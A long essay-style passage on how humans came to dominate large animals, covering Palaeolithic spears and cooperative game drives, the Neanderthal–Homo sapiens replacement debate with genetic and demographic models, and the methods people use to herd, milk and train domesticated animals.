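The oldest complete hunting weapons come from Schöningen in Germany, where archaeologists found nine wooden spears, a lance and six double-pointed sticks. They lay on an ancient lakeshore among the butchered remains of more than 50 horses. Researchers first dated the site to about 400,000 years ago and later to about 300,000. *Revised age for Schöningen hunting spears indicates intensification of Neanderthal cooperative behavior* (Hutson, Bittmann and colleagues, 2025) dates it to about 200,000.

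The new date relies on amino acids, the building blocks of protein, most of which can take a left-handed or a right-handed form. Living things make almost only the left-handed form, which slowly converts into the right-handed form after death. Hutson and colleagues measured how much had converted in the hard lids of four freshwater snails buried with the spears, and compared the results with lids from other sites whose ages were better known. The four lids had changed much less than those from sites about 400,000 years old. The sample is small, though, and the supporting tests on horse teeth and tiny crustaceans are still experimental.

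The revised date probably makes the hunters Neanderthals rather than an earlier species. Spears are older than that, since a broken wooden spear tip from Clacton in England is about 400,000 years old. Hutson and colleagues infer that the Schöningen hunters worked together, since they repeatedly ambushed whole family groups of horses. If so, hominins had both spears and group hunting for well over 100,000 years before the main wave of extinctions. Some large species disappeared earlier, perhaps partly because of hominins, but spears and group hunting did not immediately give hominins power over large animals everywhere. Svenning and colleagues suggest that modern humans did more damage because there were more of them and their technology and social organisation kept improving.

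Killing from further away was one improvement, because a hunter who thrusts a spear has to stand within reach of horns and hooves. In a 2019 study by Annemieke Milks and colleagues, trained javelin throwers using copies of a Schöningen spear could hit a target 20 metres away. Spear-throwers, which lengthen the throwing arm, and bows later increased that distance.

Being able to attack from a distance probably mattered most against the largest animals. Many of them had no predators as adults, so they had little reason to run from something as small as a person. Standing firm protects a large animal from a lion but not from a volley of spears, just as it doesn't protect a gorilla from a gun.

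Weapons without organisation are much less useful against animals that flee. Pronghorn, the antelope-like grazers of western North America, have excellent eyesight and can reach 100 kilometres an hour. Boyd and Richerson write in *Large-scale cooperation in small-scale foraging societies* (2022) that lone hunters had difficulty catching them, and that lone hunters with bows had little success with caribou.

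One person can also start a fire that burns a whole valley. Hunters have used fire to drive animals towards waiting companions and to clear land for fresh grass. Sandom and colleagues point out that at a well-studied site in north-eastern Australia, large animals declined before the vegetation changed. This counts against some researchers' theory that fires caused Australia's extinctions by destroying the animals' food. The fires there may have been partly a result of the extinctions, because large grazers were no longer eating the plants that burned.

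### Driving herds

Head-Smashed-In, a cliff in southern Alberta where people killed bison for thousands of years, is a clear example of hunters using organisation in place of weapons. Although a bison can weigh more than half a tonne, it can turn sharply at full speed, so one that sees a cliff edge will usually avoid it unless the animals behind push it over.

The hunters marked out converging lanes several kilometres long with piles of stones, branches and hides, and many men and women stood behind the piles. The bison walked slowly along the lanes towards the cliff. When the herd was a few hundred metres from the edge, a crowd closed in behind it and started a stampede. The people then had to skin and butcher hundreds of animals before the meat spoiled. To extract the fat, they boiled crushed bones in pits lined with hide, using thousands of heated stones carried from a riverbed six kilometres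 away.

No weapon available at the time could have killed so many bison at once. The hunt at Head-Smashed-In required a large group, which needed few weapons until the bison were already dead or injured. One person with a spear could have done almost nothing there. The drive also relied on the bison's habit of running together.

Boyd and Richerson use such hunts to argue that foragers regularly cooperated in groups of a hundred or more, rather than only in bands of 20 or 30. The evidence for their figures varies in quality.

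| Hunt | People involved | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Caribou drive near the Coppermine River, Canada, 1771 | 350 to 600 | A traveller's observation |
| Bison driven into a ravine in Colorado, about 8,500 years ago | about 150 | About 26 tonnes of meat |
| Pronghorn hunts in western North America | 18 to more than 100 | Five ethnographic accounts |
| 43 pronghorn corrals in north-eastern Nevada | 143 on average | Length of fence, assuming construction in one day |

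The last figure could easily be too high. If the builders took a week instead of a day, about 20 people could have built an average corral. Pronghorn hunts often lasted more than two weeks, so people may not have been in a hurry. Boyd and Richerson looked specifically for evidence of large-scale cooperation, and they acknowledge that their cases are not a random sample. The cases therefore show that foragers could organise hundreds of people without chiefs or farms, but not how common this was.

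Cooperation on this scale is hard to explain. In a line of 300 people, someone who stays at home barely changes the chance of success and still gets meat. Anyone who punished the shirker would bear all the trouble, while everyone shared the benefit. In a small band, people can solve this problem by helping relatives, returning favours and confronting anyone who takes advantage. Boyd and Richerson think that larger groups also needed shared norms, which probably depended on language and cumulative culture. On this view, people had to learn to cooperate in large groups, much as they had to learn to make a bow.

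In the Near East, hunters built stone drive lanes. Pilots who saw them in the 1920s called them *desert kites* because their long, low walls converge on an enclosure and look from above like a kite with tails. Researchers have since found more than 6,000 between Arabia and Central Asia. Some have walls that run for kilometres, and many enclosures have deep pits around the edge that gazelles fell into. In 2023 Rémy Crassard and colleagues described engravings from Jordan and Saudi Arabia, roughly 8,000 years old, that show nearby kites to scale. Building a kite took a great deal of labour, but a much smaller group could presumably use it for generations afterwards, since the walls helped steer the animals as a line of people did on the Plains. Svenning and colleagues note that mass killing contributed to the near-extinction of wild hoofed animals in the Levant.

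The large extinctions probably didn't require drives of this size. *How Human Hunters Hunt* describes a cave painting, at least 43,900 years old, that archaeologists have interpreted as a game drive, but most of the firm evidence for drives is much later. In North America, very large drives over cliffs became common only about 6,000 years ago, long after most of the continent's giant animals had gone. The animals that people drove in the greatest numbers, bison, caribou and pronghorn, breed faster than elephants, and they survived. Hundreds of people working together could kill bison for thousands of years without exhausting the herds. Small parties with spears could have wiped out animals that bred more slowly.

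Commercial hunters with rifles reduced the American bison from tens of millions to fewer than a thousand in the nineteenth century. *Why Do Humans Hunt Cooperatively?* (2024), an analysis of 139 recorded cases, found that communal drives worked best on herding animals that flee early and run fast. Such drives had largely disappeared by the end of the nineteenth century, partly because colonisation disrupted Indigenous societies and partly because repeating rifles and dogs made it easier to hunt in small groups. Better weapons had replaced much of the cooperation needed during a hunt, although hunters now depended on distant gunsmiths and hide buyers.

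### Cooperation without weapons

Wolves and chimpanzees hunt in groups but have to kill with their bodies. Chimpanzees mostly catch animals much smaller than themselves, such as red colobus monkeys. Some of their cooperation may be less organised than it looks. *Chaos or collaboration?* (ASU News, 2015) describes a study of three chimpanzee communities in which certain individuals, called "impact hunters", tended to attack first, and others then used the confusion to catch monkeys for themselves. In two of the communities, the chimpanzees hunted less often after impact hunters died or stopped hunting. Boesch reported closer teamwork at Taï, where some chimpanzees drive the monkeys while others block their escape, so cooperation may differ between populations.

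Wolves can bring down animals much larger than themselves, but adding wolves helps only up to a point. In Yellowstone National Park, Daniel MacNulty and colleagues found that a pack's success against elk stopped improving beyond about four wolves, apparently because the others held back. Success against bison, which are more dangerous, kept improving with pack size up to about a dozen wolves. A wolf still has to get close enough to bite, and a kick can break its jaw. Packs therefore take many young, old and weak animals, and healthy adults often escape.

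Cooperation without weapons can make animals formidable predators, as it does for the chimpanzees at Ngogo. But neither chimpanzees nor wolves can kill nearly every kind of large animal they meet, whereas people with spears could. Wolves also lived alongside mammoths, horses and bison for hundreds of thousands of years without wiping them out.

### People as predators today

Modern weapons have made healthy adults easy to kill. In 2015 Chris Darimont and colleagues compared 2,125 estimates of how much of a prey population humans and other predators kill each year. Fisheries took adult fish at about 14 times the typical rate of other predators. On land, hunters killed large carnivores at about nine times the rate that large carnivores kill one another. Adults matter more than young animals to a population's survival, because they are already breeding and many of the young would have died anyway.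 These rates reflect engines, guns and world markets, so we can infer little from them about how Ice Age hunters lived. But they show that technology can remove the protection that size, strength and maturity once gave an animal.

Svenning and colleagues calculate that about 47 percent of living mammal species weighing 10 kilograms or more face some threat of extinction. ScienceAlert's *Humans to Blame for Megafauna Extinctions, New Study Suggests* cites a 2019 finding that hunting for meat endangers about 98 percent of threatened large species. Populations can recover quickly where people have become more tolerant of them. Since the 1960s, Europe's bison have increased more than 160-fold and its wolves about 19-fold.

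Animals seem to treat people as unusually dangerous. In 2023 Liana Zanette and colleagues reported an experiment at waterholes in and around South Africa's Kruger National Park, which has one of the world's largest lion populations. When an animal came to drink, a hidden speaker played people talking calmly, lions growling, hunting sounds (dogs and gunshots), or birdsong. Across 19 species, animals were about twice as likely to run from human voices as from lions or hunting sounds, and they left the water about 40 percent sooner. Elephants and rhinoceroses, which have little to fear from lions as adults, also left sooner when they heard people.

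A human voice alone frightened the animals, even though they could not see a weapon or a hunting party. They may have learned this fear from recent hunting or from watching their mothers run. But one would also expect a strong fear of people in animals whose ancestors survived two million years near hominins. Mammoths and ground sloths in the Americas had no such history when the first hunters arrived.

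## Homo sapiens and the Neanderthals

Neanderthals offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison with *Homo sapiens*, because the two species had far more in common than people and chimpanzees do. Their lineages split only about 600,000 years ago. Neanderthals also hunted large animals in groups, and their brains were at least as large as ours. They lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago until about 40,000 years ago, and disappeared within several thousand years of *Homo sapiens* settling in Europe.

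### Contact and interbreeding

People of non-African descent get about 2 to 3 percent of their ancestry from Neanderthals. In *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, Sümer, Rougier and colleagues (2024) dated the interbreeding using DNA from six people found at Ranis in Germany and a woman from Zlatý kůň in Czechia. A child with one Neanderthal parent inherits a full set of Neanderthal chromosomes, which break into shorter pieces over later generations. The pieces in the Ranis genomes were long enough to place the interbreeding only about 80 generations earlier, with a range of 56 to 98. With 29 years per generation and a radiocarbon date of about 45,000 years for one of the bodies, this gives a date of 45,000 to 49,000 years ago. Leonardo Iasi and colleagues published a similar estimate the same month, 43,500 to 50,500 years ago, based on more than 300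 ancient and present-day genomes.

The modern humans at Ranis belonged to a population of only a few hundred, which did not replace the Neanderthals and has no known descendants. The Zlatý kůň woman, who lived 230 kilometres away, was a fifth- or sixth-degree relative of two of them. Some of the first modern humans in Europe therefore died out, as the Neanderthals did, so whatever advantage the species had did not protect every group.

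*Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel et al., 2026) reports that all 13 modern human genomes from Eurasia that are more than 40,000 years old contain Neanderthal DNA, and that four of these people had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to ten generations back. None of the 16 late Neanderthals with comparable data had a recent modern human ancestor. This may be because the children of mixed couples mostly grew up among modern humans, or because interbreeding affected only a few Neanderthal groups that nobody has sampled.

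### Brains and the TKTL1 gene

Neanderthal brains were longer and lower than ours, and some researchers think this difference in shape reflects a difference in ability. *Reconstructing the Neanderthal brain using computational anatomy* estimates that early *Homo sapiens* had a relatively larger cerebellum than Neanderthals. The cerebellum, at the back of the skull, helps coordinate movement and thought. Living people with a larger cerebellum for their brain size tend to do somewhat better on tests of attention, language and working memory.

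*Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered* (Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues, 2026) compares the differences in brain anatomy between Neanderthals and modern humans with those between populations alive today, and finds that living populations differ more. From the link between anatomy and test scores in living people, Schoenemann and colleagues predict a cognitive gap of at most 0.14 standard deviations. With a gap of 0.14, a randomly chosen modern human would outscore a randomly chosen Neanderthal about 54 percent of the time. Schoenemann told Live Science that brain anatomy is only weakly correlated with cognition (*Neanderthals' brains weren't to blame for their demise, new study suggests*). This removes most of the argument that skull shape shows a cognitive difference, but Neanderthals could still have thought differently in ways that leave no trace on a skull.

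The genetic argument concerns TKTL1, a gene that affects how the brain grows before birth. Nearly everyone alive today has a version that differs from the Neanderthal one by a single amino acid. In *Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex of modern humans*, Pinson, Xing and colleagues (2022) put both versions into developing mouse and ferret brains. They also edited the Neanderthal version into organoids, small clumps of human brain tissue grown in a dish. The modern version produced more of the cells that make neurons in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. They suggested that modern humans therefore had more neocortex than Neanderthals.

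But some living people have the Neanderthal version of TKTL1, as Herai, Semendeferi and Muotri (2023) pointed out in *Comment on "Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex"*. Pinson, Maricic and Zeberg (2023) replied in *Response to Comment* that they already knew this, and that their claim was about the developing brain, not adults.

Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults*, then looked for the variant in living adults. They found 62 carriers among some 450,000 volunteers in a British health database. Five unrelated carriers had brain scans, and their frontal lobes were mostly within the middle half of the range for 2,145 similar people without the variant. Male carriers are the most informative because the gene is on the X chromosome, so men have no second copy to compensate. Four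 of the nine men whose education Molz and colleagues examined had a degree. Five scans and nine men can't exclude a small effect, and health volunteers tend to be better educated than average. But the results make it very unlikely that this one change explains why Neanderthals disappeared. Many small genetic differences could still have had a combined effect, but nobody has shown that they did.

### Elephants, clothes and arrows

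For most of their history, the two species had similar stone tools. Both used the *Levallois* method, in which a knapper first shapes a block of stone so that a single blow removes a flake of the intended form. Reich (2026), in *Hypothesis*, suggests that Neanderthals formed when a population with this technique spread into Europe and mixed with the people already there.

Neanderthals could also kill the largest land animals of their time. In 2023 Sabine Gaudzinski-Windheuser and colleagues described the butchered bones of more than 70 straight-tusked elephants from Neumark-Nord in Germany, about 125,000 years old. Most were adult males, which weighed up to 13 tonnes. Scavengers would have found a mix of ages and sexes, so the researchers concluded that Neanderthals hunted the elephants and probably chose males because they lived alone. They estimated that a ten-tonne elephant could feed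 100 people for a month. Either Neanderthals sometimes gathered in larger groups than archaeologists had assumed, or they knew how to preserve meat.

The evidence for better clothing among modern humans is indirect. In 2016 Mark Collard and colleagues compared animal bones from European sites and found more hares, wolves, foxes and members of the weasel family at modern human sites than at Neanderthal sites. Arctic peoples have used the fur of such animals to trim hoods and cuffs, so modern humans may have sewn fitted clothes while Neanderthals wore something more like capes. But people also eat hares, and Neanderthals in France were working hides with specially smoothed bone tools around 50,000 years ago.

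Bows would have given modern humans a clearer advantage. In 2023 Laure Metz and colleagues argued that tiny stone points from Mandrin, a cave in southern France, were arrowheads. The points are about 54,000 years old and come from a layer that also held a modern human child's tooth. Many are under a centimetre wide, too small to be of much use on a heavy spear, and they have the kind of damage arrowheads suffer on impact. Neanderthals lived in the cave before and after, and seem to have made nothing similar.

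Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018), in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*, report that most archaeologists credit modern humans with better technology, while a minority see no substantial gap and think Neanderthals were simply outnumbered. The evidence that Neanderthals hunted elephants is a serious problem for any claim that they were poor hunters. It is less relevant to the last Neanderthals, who lived 80,000 years later and had to compete for food with another hominin.

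### Two collective brains

Henrich told Patel that modern humans may have been slightly worse than Neanderthals at solving problems individually, since Neanderthals had larger brains. He thinks modern humans' advantage was population size. Ancient DNA suggests that Neanderthals lived in very small groups and that the people who replaced them belonged to a larger population, so modern humans would have had the larger collective brain.

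Some Neanderthal groups were small. In 2022 Laurits Skov and colleagues published DNA from 11 Neanderthals from Chagyrskaya Cave in southern Siberia, including a father and his teenage daughter. Their community probably had about 20 members, judging by its low genetic diversity, and women seem to have moved in from other groups. In 2024 Ludovic Slimak and colleagues described "Thorin", a Neanderthal from Mandrin whose lineage had apparently not mixed with its neighbours for about 50,000 years.

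The argument that Thorin's lineage was isolated for a long time depends on his age. Radiocarbon dating makes him roughly 50,000 years old, but Bossoms Mesa and colleagues estimated from his maternal DNA, without using the radiocarbon date, that he is more than 100,000 years old. If he did live that early, his lineage need not have been isolated for long. A tooth from Couvin in Belgium belongs to the same maternal lineage, so that lineage may have been widespread.

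The largest set of late Neanderthal genomes fits poorly with the idea that they lived in isolated groups. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues studied 27 individuals from ten sites in Belgium and France, and found no close relatives among those they could test. Their best-preserved genome had none of the long identical stretches that come from recent mating between relatives. Harmful mutations had not built up over time either. Benjamin Peter, one of the researchers, told Day (2026), in *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*, that the population did not seem to be dying out. Kuta (2026), in *What Killed the Neanderthals?*, describes research that puts more emphasis on low diversity, because most Neanderthals after 60,000 years ago came from a single lineage that had survived a cold period. Both findings could be right, since a population can have little diversity without losing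 more.

The first modern humans in Europe were no less inbred than Neanderthals. Sümer and colleagues measured the share of each genome in which the copies from both parents match over long stretches. It was 5.2 percent in a man from Ranis, 7.2 percent in the Zlatý kůň woman and 7.0 percent in a Neanderthal from Croatia. But the two modern humans had about four times as many differences between their parental copies as Neanderthals did, which means that their ancestors had long belonged to a much larger population.

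This helps Henrich's explanation, because a band of a few hundred could have arrived with know-how that thousands of people had developed. But genes are an imperfect measure of a collective brain, because they show who had children together, not who learned from whom. Two groups could have met every summer to exchange techniques without leaving any genetic evidence.

### When the smaller population wins

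In 2016 William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki published a model in which the two species are equally intelligent and modern humans start out with fewer people but a higher level of culture. It builds on a standard equation from ecology for two species that compete for food:

> growth in numbers = r × N × (1 − (N + b × rivals) / M)

N is the size of the population, and r is how fast it grows when food is plentiful. M is the number of people the land can support, and b is how much one rival reduces the food supply compared with one more member of the same species. The new part is that M depends on culture, because better techniques get more food from the same land.

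Suppose a valley can support 1,000 Neanderthals or, with better techniques, 2,000 modern humans. If each modern human uses 40 percent as much of the Neanderthals' food as another Neanderthal would, 2,000 modern humans use as much as 800 Neanderthals. Both species survive, with about 240 Neanderthals and 1,900 modern humans. If the figure is 60 percent, the modern humans use as much as 1,200 Neanderthals, more than the valley can support, and the Neanderthals die out. This happens even if there are 1,000 Neanderthals at the start and only about 50 modern humans. If the two species lived in almost exactly the same way, with the figure at 95 percent, techniques that supported just over 5 percent more people would be enough to drive the Neanderthals extinct. *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) uses climate simulations and the locations of sites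 to argue that the two species did exploit similar environments.

In the model, population size also affects culture, as it does in Henrich's model. Each species can therefore settle into one of two stable states, a large population with a high level of culture or a small population with a low one, and chance may determine which. A small band of newcomers could lose its techniques before it had grown enough to sustain them, so it does best if its population grows faster than its culture changes. In Stanford University's *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016), Feldman takes this as a reason to doubt that modern humans needed a mutation that improved their brains.

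The model assumes that modern humans had a cultural advantage, so it can't be evidence that they did. This advantage covers anything that helps a population support more people, including better spears and better ways of sharing food. Wakano and colleagues' later version also leaves out copying between the species, which would have let Neanderthals catch up.

### Extinction without a rival

Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, asked whether Neanderthals could have died out even if modern humans had no advantage over them. They simulated Neanderthal populations using the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers, then added hazards that conservation biologists associate with small populations.

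Inbreeding did little harm in the simulations. At the levels of harmful mutation known from living people, it threatened only populations that started with 50 members. *Allee effects*, the difficulties that animals have when there are too few of them, mattered much more. People in a thinly spread population may struggle to find a mate, for example. Vaesen and colleagues represented this with a simple formula:

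> share of women giving birth in a year = 0.33 × N / (N + A)

A is the strength of the effect. Without it, each woman has a child about every three years. In a population of 1,000, an A of 301 lengthens this interval to about four years, and all ten simulated populations died out within 10,000 years. An A of 200 lengthens it to 3.6 years, and at least one in ten died out. Recent hunter-gatherers have intervals of between 2.3 and 5.4 years, so a drop in births large enough to cause extinction would not have seemed unusual to anyone living through it.

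The model can't show how strong the effect was, because nobody has measured A for any hominin. Timing is a bigger problem. Neanderthals had survived in small numbers for hundreds of thousands of years, and if they had been equally likely to die out at any point in their 390,000-year history, the chance of extinction in a particular 5,000-year period would be about one in 80. Vaesen and colleagues accept that modern humans may have contributed, perhaps just by settling between Neanderthal groups and isolating them. They offer small numbers alone as a null hypothesis, the simplest explanation that others have to beat. The philosophers Currie and Meneganzin agree that demography was probably critical but object to treating it as a separate explanation, since how many people survive depends partly on their competitors and surroundings.

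Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, explain the timing of the replacement without assuming that either species was superior. In their model, groups of both species die out at random and others take their place. Modern humans keep arriving from Africa while few Neanderthals go the other way, so Europe eventually fills with modern humans. The number of modern humans also mattered in the simulations described in *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026), where climate rarely drove the Neanderthals extinct unless the modern human population grew large.

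### Tools or numbers

These models make it hard to argue that modern humans must have been individually cleverer, because the Neanderthals disappear in all of them without that assumption. They are much less useful for deciding whether technology or social life explains the outcome. Gilpin and his co-authors represent both with a single level of culture, and a larger population could have led to better tools or resulted from them.

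If the points from Mandrin cave are arrowheads, modern humans brought bows to France some 14,000 years before the Neanderthals disappeared. Neanderthals nevertheless reoccupied the cave afterwards. The people at Ranis also made different stone tools from their neighbours', but they died out. Both groups seem to have been small, which suggests that better weapons could not secure a region without enough people to use them and replace losses. But the Neanderthals of Belgium and France were apparently well connected and still disappeared, so connections between groups were not enough either.

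Henrich argues that the newcomers had a package of advantages. He compares them with the Inuit, who spread from Alaska to Greenland and replaced the Dorset people. The Inuit had bows, dog sleds and whaling boats, and customs that kept distant communities in touch. The Dorset probably once had better technology themselves, but as they spread out, their languages diverged, communities lost contact and tools disappeared. The Inuit and the Dorset belonged to the same species, so the comparison shows that one people can replace another without any difference in brains. It can't separate the effects of technology from those of social customs, because the Inuit arrived with both.

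## How people control domesticated animals

Most of the mammals that people dominate today are livestock, and people decide where they go, what they eat and which of them breed. One person and a dog can move a flock of sheep, and an elephant may weigh fifty times as much as its keeper. Nobody could control these animals by strength alone, so they seem to be the best evidence that people use social means to control the animals they dominate.

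A tame animal has become used to people during its own life, whereas *domestication* changes a species genetically over many generations of living with people.

### Which animals people can domesticate

The Victorian scientist Francis Galton wondered how prehistoric people had domesticated cattle, sheep and dogs when his contemporaries could not domesticate a single important new species. In *The First Steps Towards the Domestication of Animals* (1865), he collected travellers' reports of people who kept young wild animals as pets, such as women in the Amazon who suckled baby monkeys. Galton reckoned that people had made thousands of half-conscious attempts at domestication every year since ancient times, so they had already tried every suitable species.

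Most pets never founded a domestic breed, and Galton thought the animals' own qualities explained this. The 1883 reprint, *Domestication of Animals*, lists six conditions: the animal should be hardy, have an inborn liking for people, enjoy comfort, be useful, breed freely and be easy to tend. Affection alone was not enough. A Shetland fisherman raised a friendly seal that grew up to push children about and snap at strangers. When he dropped it in the sea far from home, it returned within a day or two, but he had no use for it and no reason to raise more.

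Animals were easy to tend mainly if they lived in herds. A herdsman who sees one ox in a forest knows that the rest are near, and if they are frightened, they run off together. In *Inquiries into Human Faculty*, Galton compared solitary animals to water escaping between a herdsman's fingers.

In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), the geographer Jared Diamond argues that people can domesticate a large mammal only if it lives in herds with a well-developed rank order, so that a person can take the leader's place. The species must also meet several other conditions, such as breeding in captivity, and failing any one of them rules it out. According to The Human Journey's summary of the book, people had domesticated only 14 species of mammal heavier than 100 pounds (45 kilograms) before the twentieth century.

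Galton recognized cats as the obvious exception and thought they stayed for the comforts of the house. NCSE's *Domesticated* describes cats as much less domesticated than dogs, although even feral cats are friendlier to people than wildcats raised in the same way. But people rarely direct cats' movements, so cats aren't evidence that people can herd solitary animals.

Silkworms and farmed fish are more serious exceptions. Silkworms have no leader to replace. They stay on a tray of mulberry leaves because the food is there, and after thousands of years of breeding the adult moths can't fly. Young Atlantic salmon defend feeding territories against one another in the wild, but Norwegian breeders began domesticating them around 1970, and net pens now hold them by the hundred thousand. Diamond could reply that he was writing about large land mammals. Galton's claim is harder to defend, since salmon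 are a useful species that nobody had domesticated in his day.

A rank order is not enough for domestication either. Plains zebras live in small family groups with ranked mares, much as horses do, and colonists in Africa trained a few to pull carriages, but nobody produced a domestic breed. Diamond blames their temper. With only 14 successes to explain and several conditions to choose from, one can easily find some reason for each failure after the fact. The parts of both lists that hold up describe well the animals that a few people can manage in open country. People who can build a pen and breed animals inside it have a much wider choice of animals.

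### Following and fleeing

Hand-rearing relies on a young animal's instinct to stay close to its mother. Ducks and geese do this by *imprinting*, learning within a day or so of hatching what to follow. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz became known in the 1930s for the goslings that followed him. Young mammals form attachments more slowly, but the result can be similar. Galton quotes an eighteenth-century traveller in Canada who knew of two tame moose that followed their owner's canoe along the riverbank and came up to be petted whenever he landed. But each animal takes a lot of work to rear by hand, and Galton noted that house-reared animals become wilder again when they run with others of their kind.

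Sheep tend to go where their neighbours go, so it is easier to train one and let the others follow than to train the whole flock. Shepherds in central Italy trained a castrated ram, or *wether*, by walking it on a woollen rope until it responded to their touch. The English word "bellwether" comes from the bell that such an animal wore.

*Scalable Rules for Coherent Group Motion in a Gregarious Vertebrate* describes an experiment in southern France that used the same tendency. Researchers spent two weeks training ewes to walk to a panel for food when they heard a sound, then put one trained ewe into each of several small groups of sheep that didn't know about the food. Hartmann, Christensen and McGreevy (2017) review this research in *Dominance and Leadership* and note that the trained sheep never looked back, called to the others or herded them. One sheep walking away quickly may be enough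 to get the rest moving. The others could also hear the sound, which may have made them more alert, but nothing suggests that the leader needed high rank.

Driving animals from behind uses fear instead. Grandin's *Understanding Flight Zone and Point of Balance for Low Stress Handling* explains how to do this with cattle. Each animal has a *flight zone*, the distance at which it starts to move away from a person. eXtension's *What is a cow's flight zone?* says this distance can reach 300 feet (about 90 metres) for cattle on the open range, while a completely tame animal has no flight zone, so the handler has to lead it.

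The direction an animal moves depends on where the handler stands. A cow in a narrow passage moves forward if the handler is behind its shoulder and backs up if the handler is in front. A handler walking from its head towards its tail therefore makes it move forward once they pass the shoulder. Stepping back out of the flight zone as soon as the cow goes the right way relieves the pressure and teaches it that moving that way makes the person retreat. Grandin cites a specialist who loaded bulls into a trailer without any fixed equipment by relieving the pressure each time a bull looked at the trailer or stepped towards it.

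A sheepdog controls sheep through their fear of it and their attraction to one another. When a predator approaches, a sheep is safer in the middle of the flock than at the edge, so the whole flock bunches up. This doesn't move the flock in any particular direction. *Solving the shepherding problem* presents a simple rule that reproduces the main features of real dogs' herding. If the flock is too spread out, the dog goes round the strays and pushes them in. Once the sheep are together, it pushes the whole flock from behind. One dog can herd more than 80 sheep, according to *Steering herds away from dangers in dynamic environments*. This depends heavily on the sheep staying together, so the same dog would be of little use with animals that scatter, such as cats.

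### Milk and motherhood

Milking exploits a reflex that evolved to feed calves. A milker can squeeze out only a small part of a cow's milk directly. The rest stays in tiny sacs in the udder until the hormone oxytocin, which is released when a calf suckles, makes the sacs contract. Many herders therefore let the calf suckle briefly, then pull it away and take the milk themselves. *Neurophysiology of Milk Ejection and Prestimulation in Dairy Buffaloes* cites a study of 24 buffaloes in which those with their calves beside them began to give milk after 1.9 minutes instead of 3.1, and gave 9.1 kilograms a day instead of 6.7.

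Archaeologists disagree about whether early herders could have milked cows without the calf present. Balasse and Tresset (2002) studied cattle from Bercy, a Neolithic site in Paris where people killed many calves at around weaning age. They suggest that herders kept young males alive to stimulate the flow of milk and slaughtered them once the milk stopped.

Halstead and Isaakidou (2017), in *Calf mortality and milking*, doubt that early herders needed a live calf present to milk a cow. They interviewed elderly Greeks who had kept unimproved local cattle. On the island of Kythera, one man insisted that nobody milked such cows even if the calf died, because the cows would not allow it. His neighbour Foteini had milked hers for two or three months after weaning with no calf present. Other herders dressed a substitute calf in the dead one's skin, or salted it so that the cow would lick it. Unimproved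 cows could be difficult to milk, but people who wanted the milk enough could usually manage it. It is harder to say whether herders 6,000 years ago wanted it that much.

*Milkability in dam-calf contact systems* reports that touch on the teats is the main trigger for milk release in dairy cows, and that there is no good evidence that seeing or smelling the calf is enough. A hand or a machine can supply the touch. Modern dairy farmers therefore now control milk release mostly through physiology and breeding, and can do without the bond between cow and calf.

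Farmers must deceive a ewe to get her to adopt an orphan lamb. A ewe learns her lamb's smell within two to four hours of birth and then drives other lambs away, according to *Neurophysiological Mechanisms of Cow–Calf Bonding in Buffalo and Other Farm Animals*. Oregon State University Extension's *How to get ewes to adopt orphan lambs* describes several ways around this, such as rubbing the orphan with birth fluids or dressing it in the skin of the ewe's own dead lamb. Alexander, Stevens and Bradley (1989) tried six methods in *Fostering in sheep*. The three that transferred the scent of the ewe's own lamb, for instance on a cloth coat, worked 80 to 93 percent of the time.

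Farmers can also restrain the ewe. Farmers Weekly's *How to successfully wet-adopt a lamb* includes an "adopter crate", which temporarily holds the ewe's head in a lock. Either the crate or the coat, which works through the ewe's sense of smell, can get the same lamb fed.

### Elephants that train elephants

People have caught and worked elephants for more than 4,000 years, but ElephantVoices' *Elephants in captivity* describes these elephants as tame rather than domesticated. They breed poorly in captivity, so owners kept capturing wild ones to replace them. A survey of India's elephants by the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, cites an estimate that people captured 30,000 to 50,000 on the subcontinent between 1868 and 1980. Some catchers threw nooses from the backs of tame elephants, and old Sanskrit texts describe using females as decoys to attract males looking for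 mates.

Tame elephants still help to train wild ones. Vadgama observed the process at two camps in southern India (*Elephant Training in Karnataka*, 2025). Four or five experienced elephants push the captive into a log enclosure about five metres square, where it stays for up to three months. Keepers tie its neck and legs, and when it tries to break out, they shout, beat the ground and sometimes jab it with blunt sticks. After it gives up, one keeper starts to call it gently and bring it food. Later it goes out for a few hours a day, surrounded by trained elephants so that it can't escape.

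Taming a captured wild elephant depends very little on winning its trust at the start. Trained elephants serve mostly as a moving barrier, although the captive probably also finds their presence calming. Working for Animals' *Helping Captive Elephants* quotes a 1922 manual in which the trainer teaches a wild elephant to halt by hitting it between the eyes at the moment the tame ones stop. Because the two happen together, it is impossible to tell whether the blow or the tame elephants' example teaches it to halt.

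Vadgama reports that wild-caught elephants took an average of 17.4 months to train and camp-born ones 10.4, though the individual records for the main camp give averages closer to 18 and 8 months. The camp-born elephants had known their keepers since birth, but they also started training younger, so familiarity can't explain the whole difference.

The elephant Bangalore Ganesha is a counterexample to Galton's belief that an elephant submits for good to the first man who defeats it. He began training at the age of two, killed his keeper at seven, and later killed another keeper and two drivers. He now lives in the forest on a 300-foot chain, and keepers avoid direct contact with him.

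### Whether a rider replaces a high-ranking horse

Many trainers believe, as Diamond does, that horses obey people because the person takes the place of a high-ranking horse. The usual demonstration takes place in a round pen, where the trainer drives the horse away with gestures and noise, then steps into its path to make it turn. When the trainer stops, the horse slows down, comes over and follows. On the popular view, it has accepted the trainer as its leader.

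Hartmann and colleagues attribute the horse's approach to ordinary learning. Being chased is unpleasant, and the chasing stops when the horse approaches, so the horse learns to approach. Psychologists call this *negative reinforcement*, or relief learning, and it is also how Grandin's cattle learn to walk into a pen. Food and other rewards also contribute. Horses given food during training stayed closer to the trainer afterwards.

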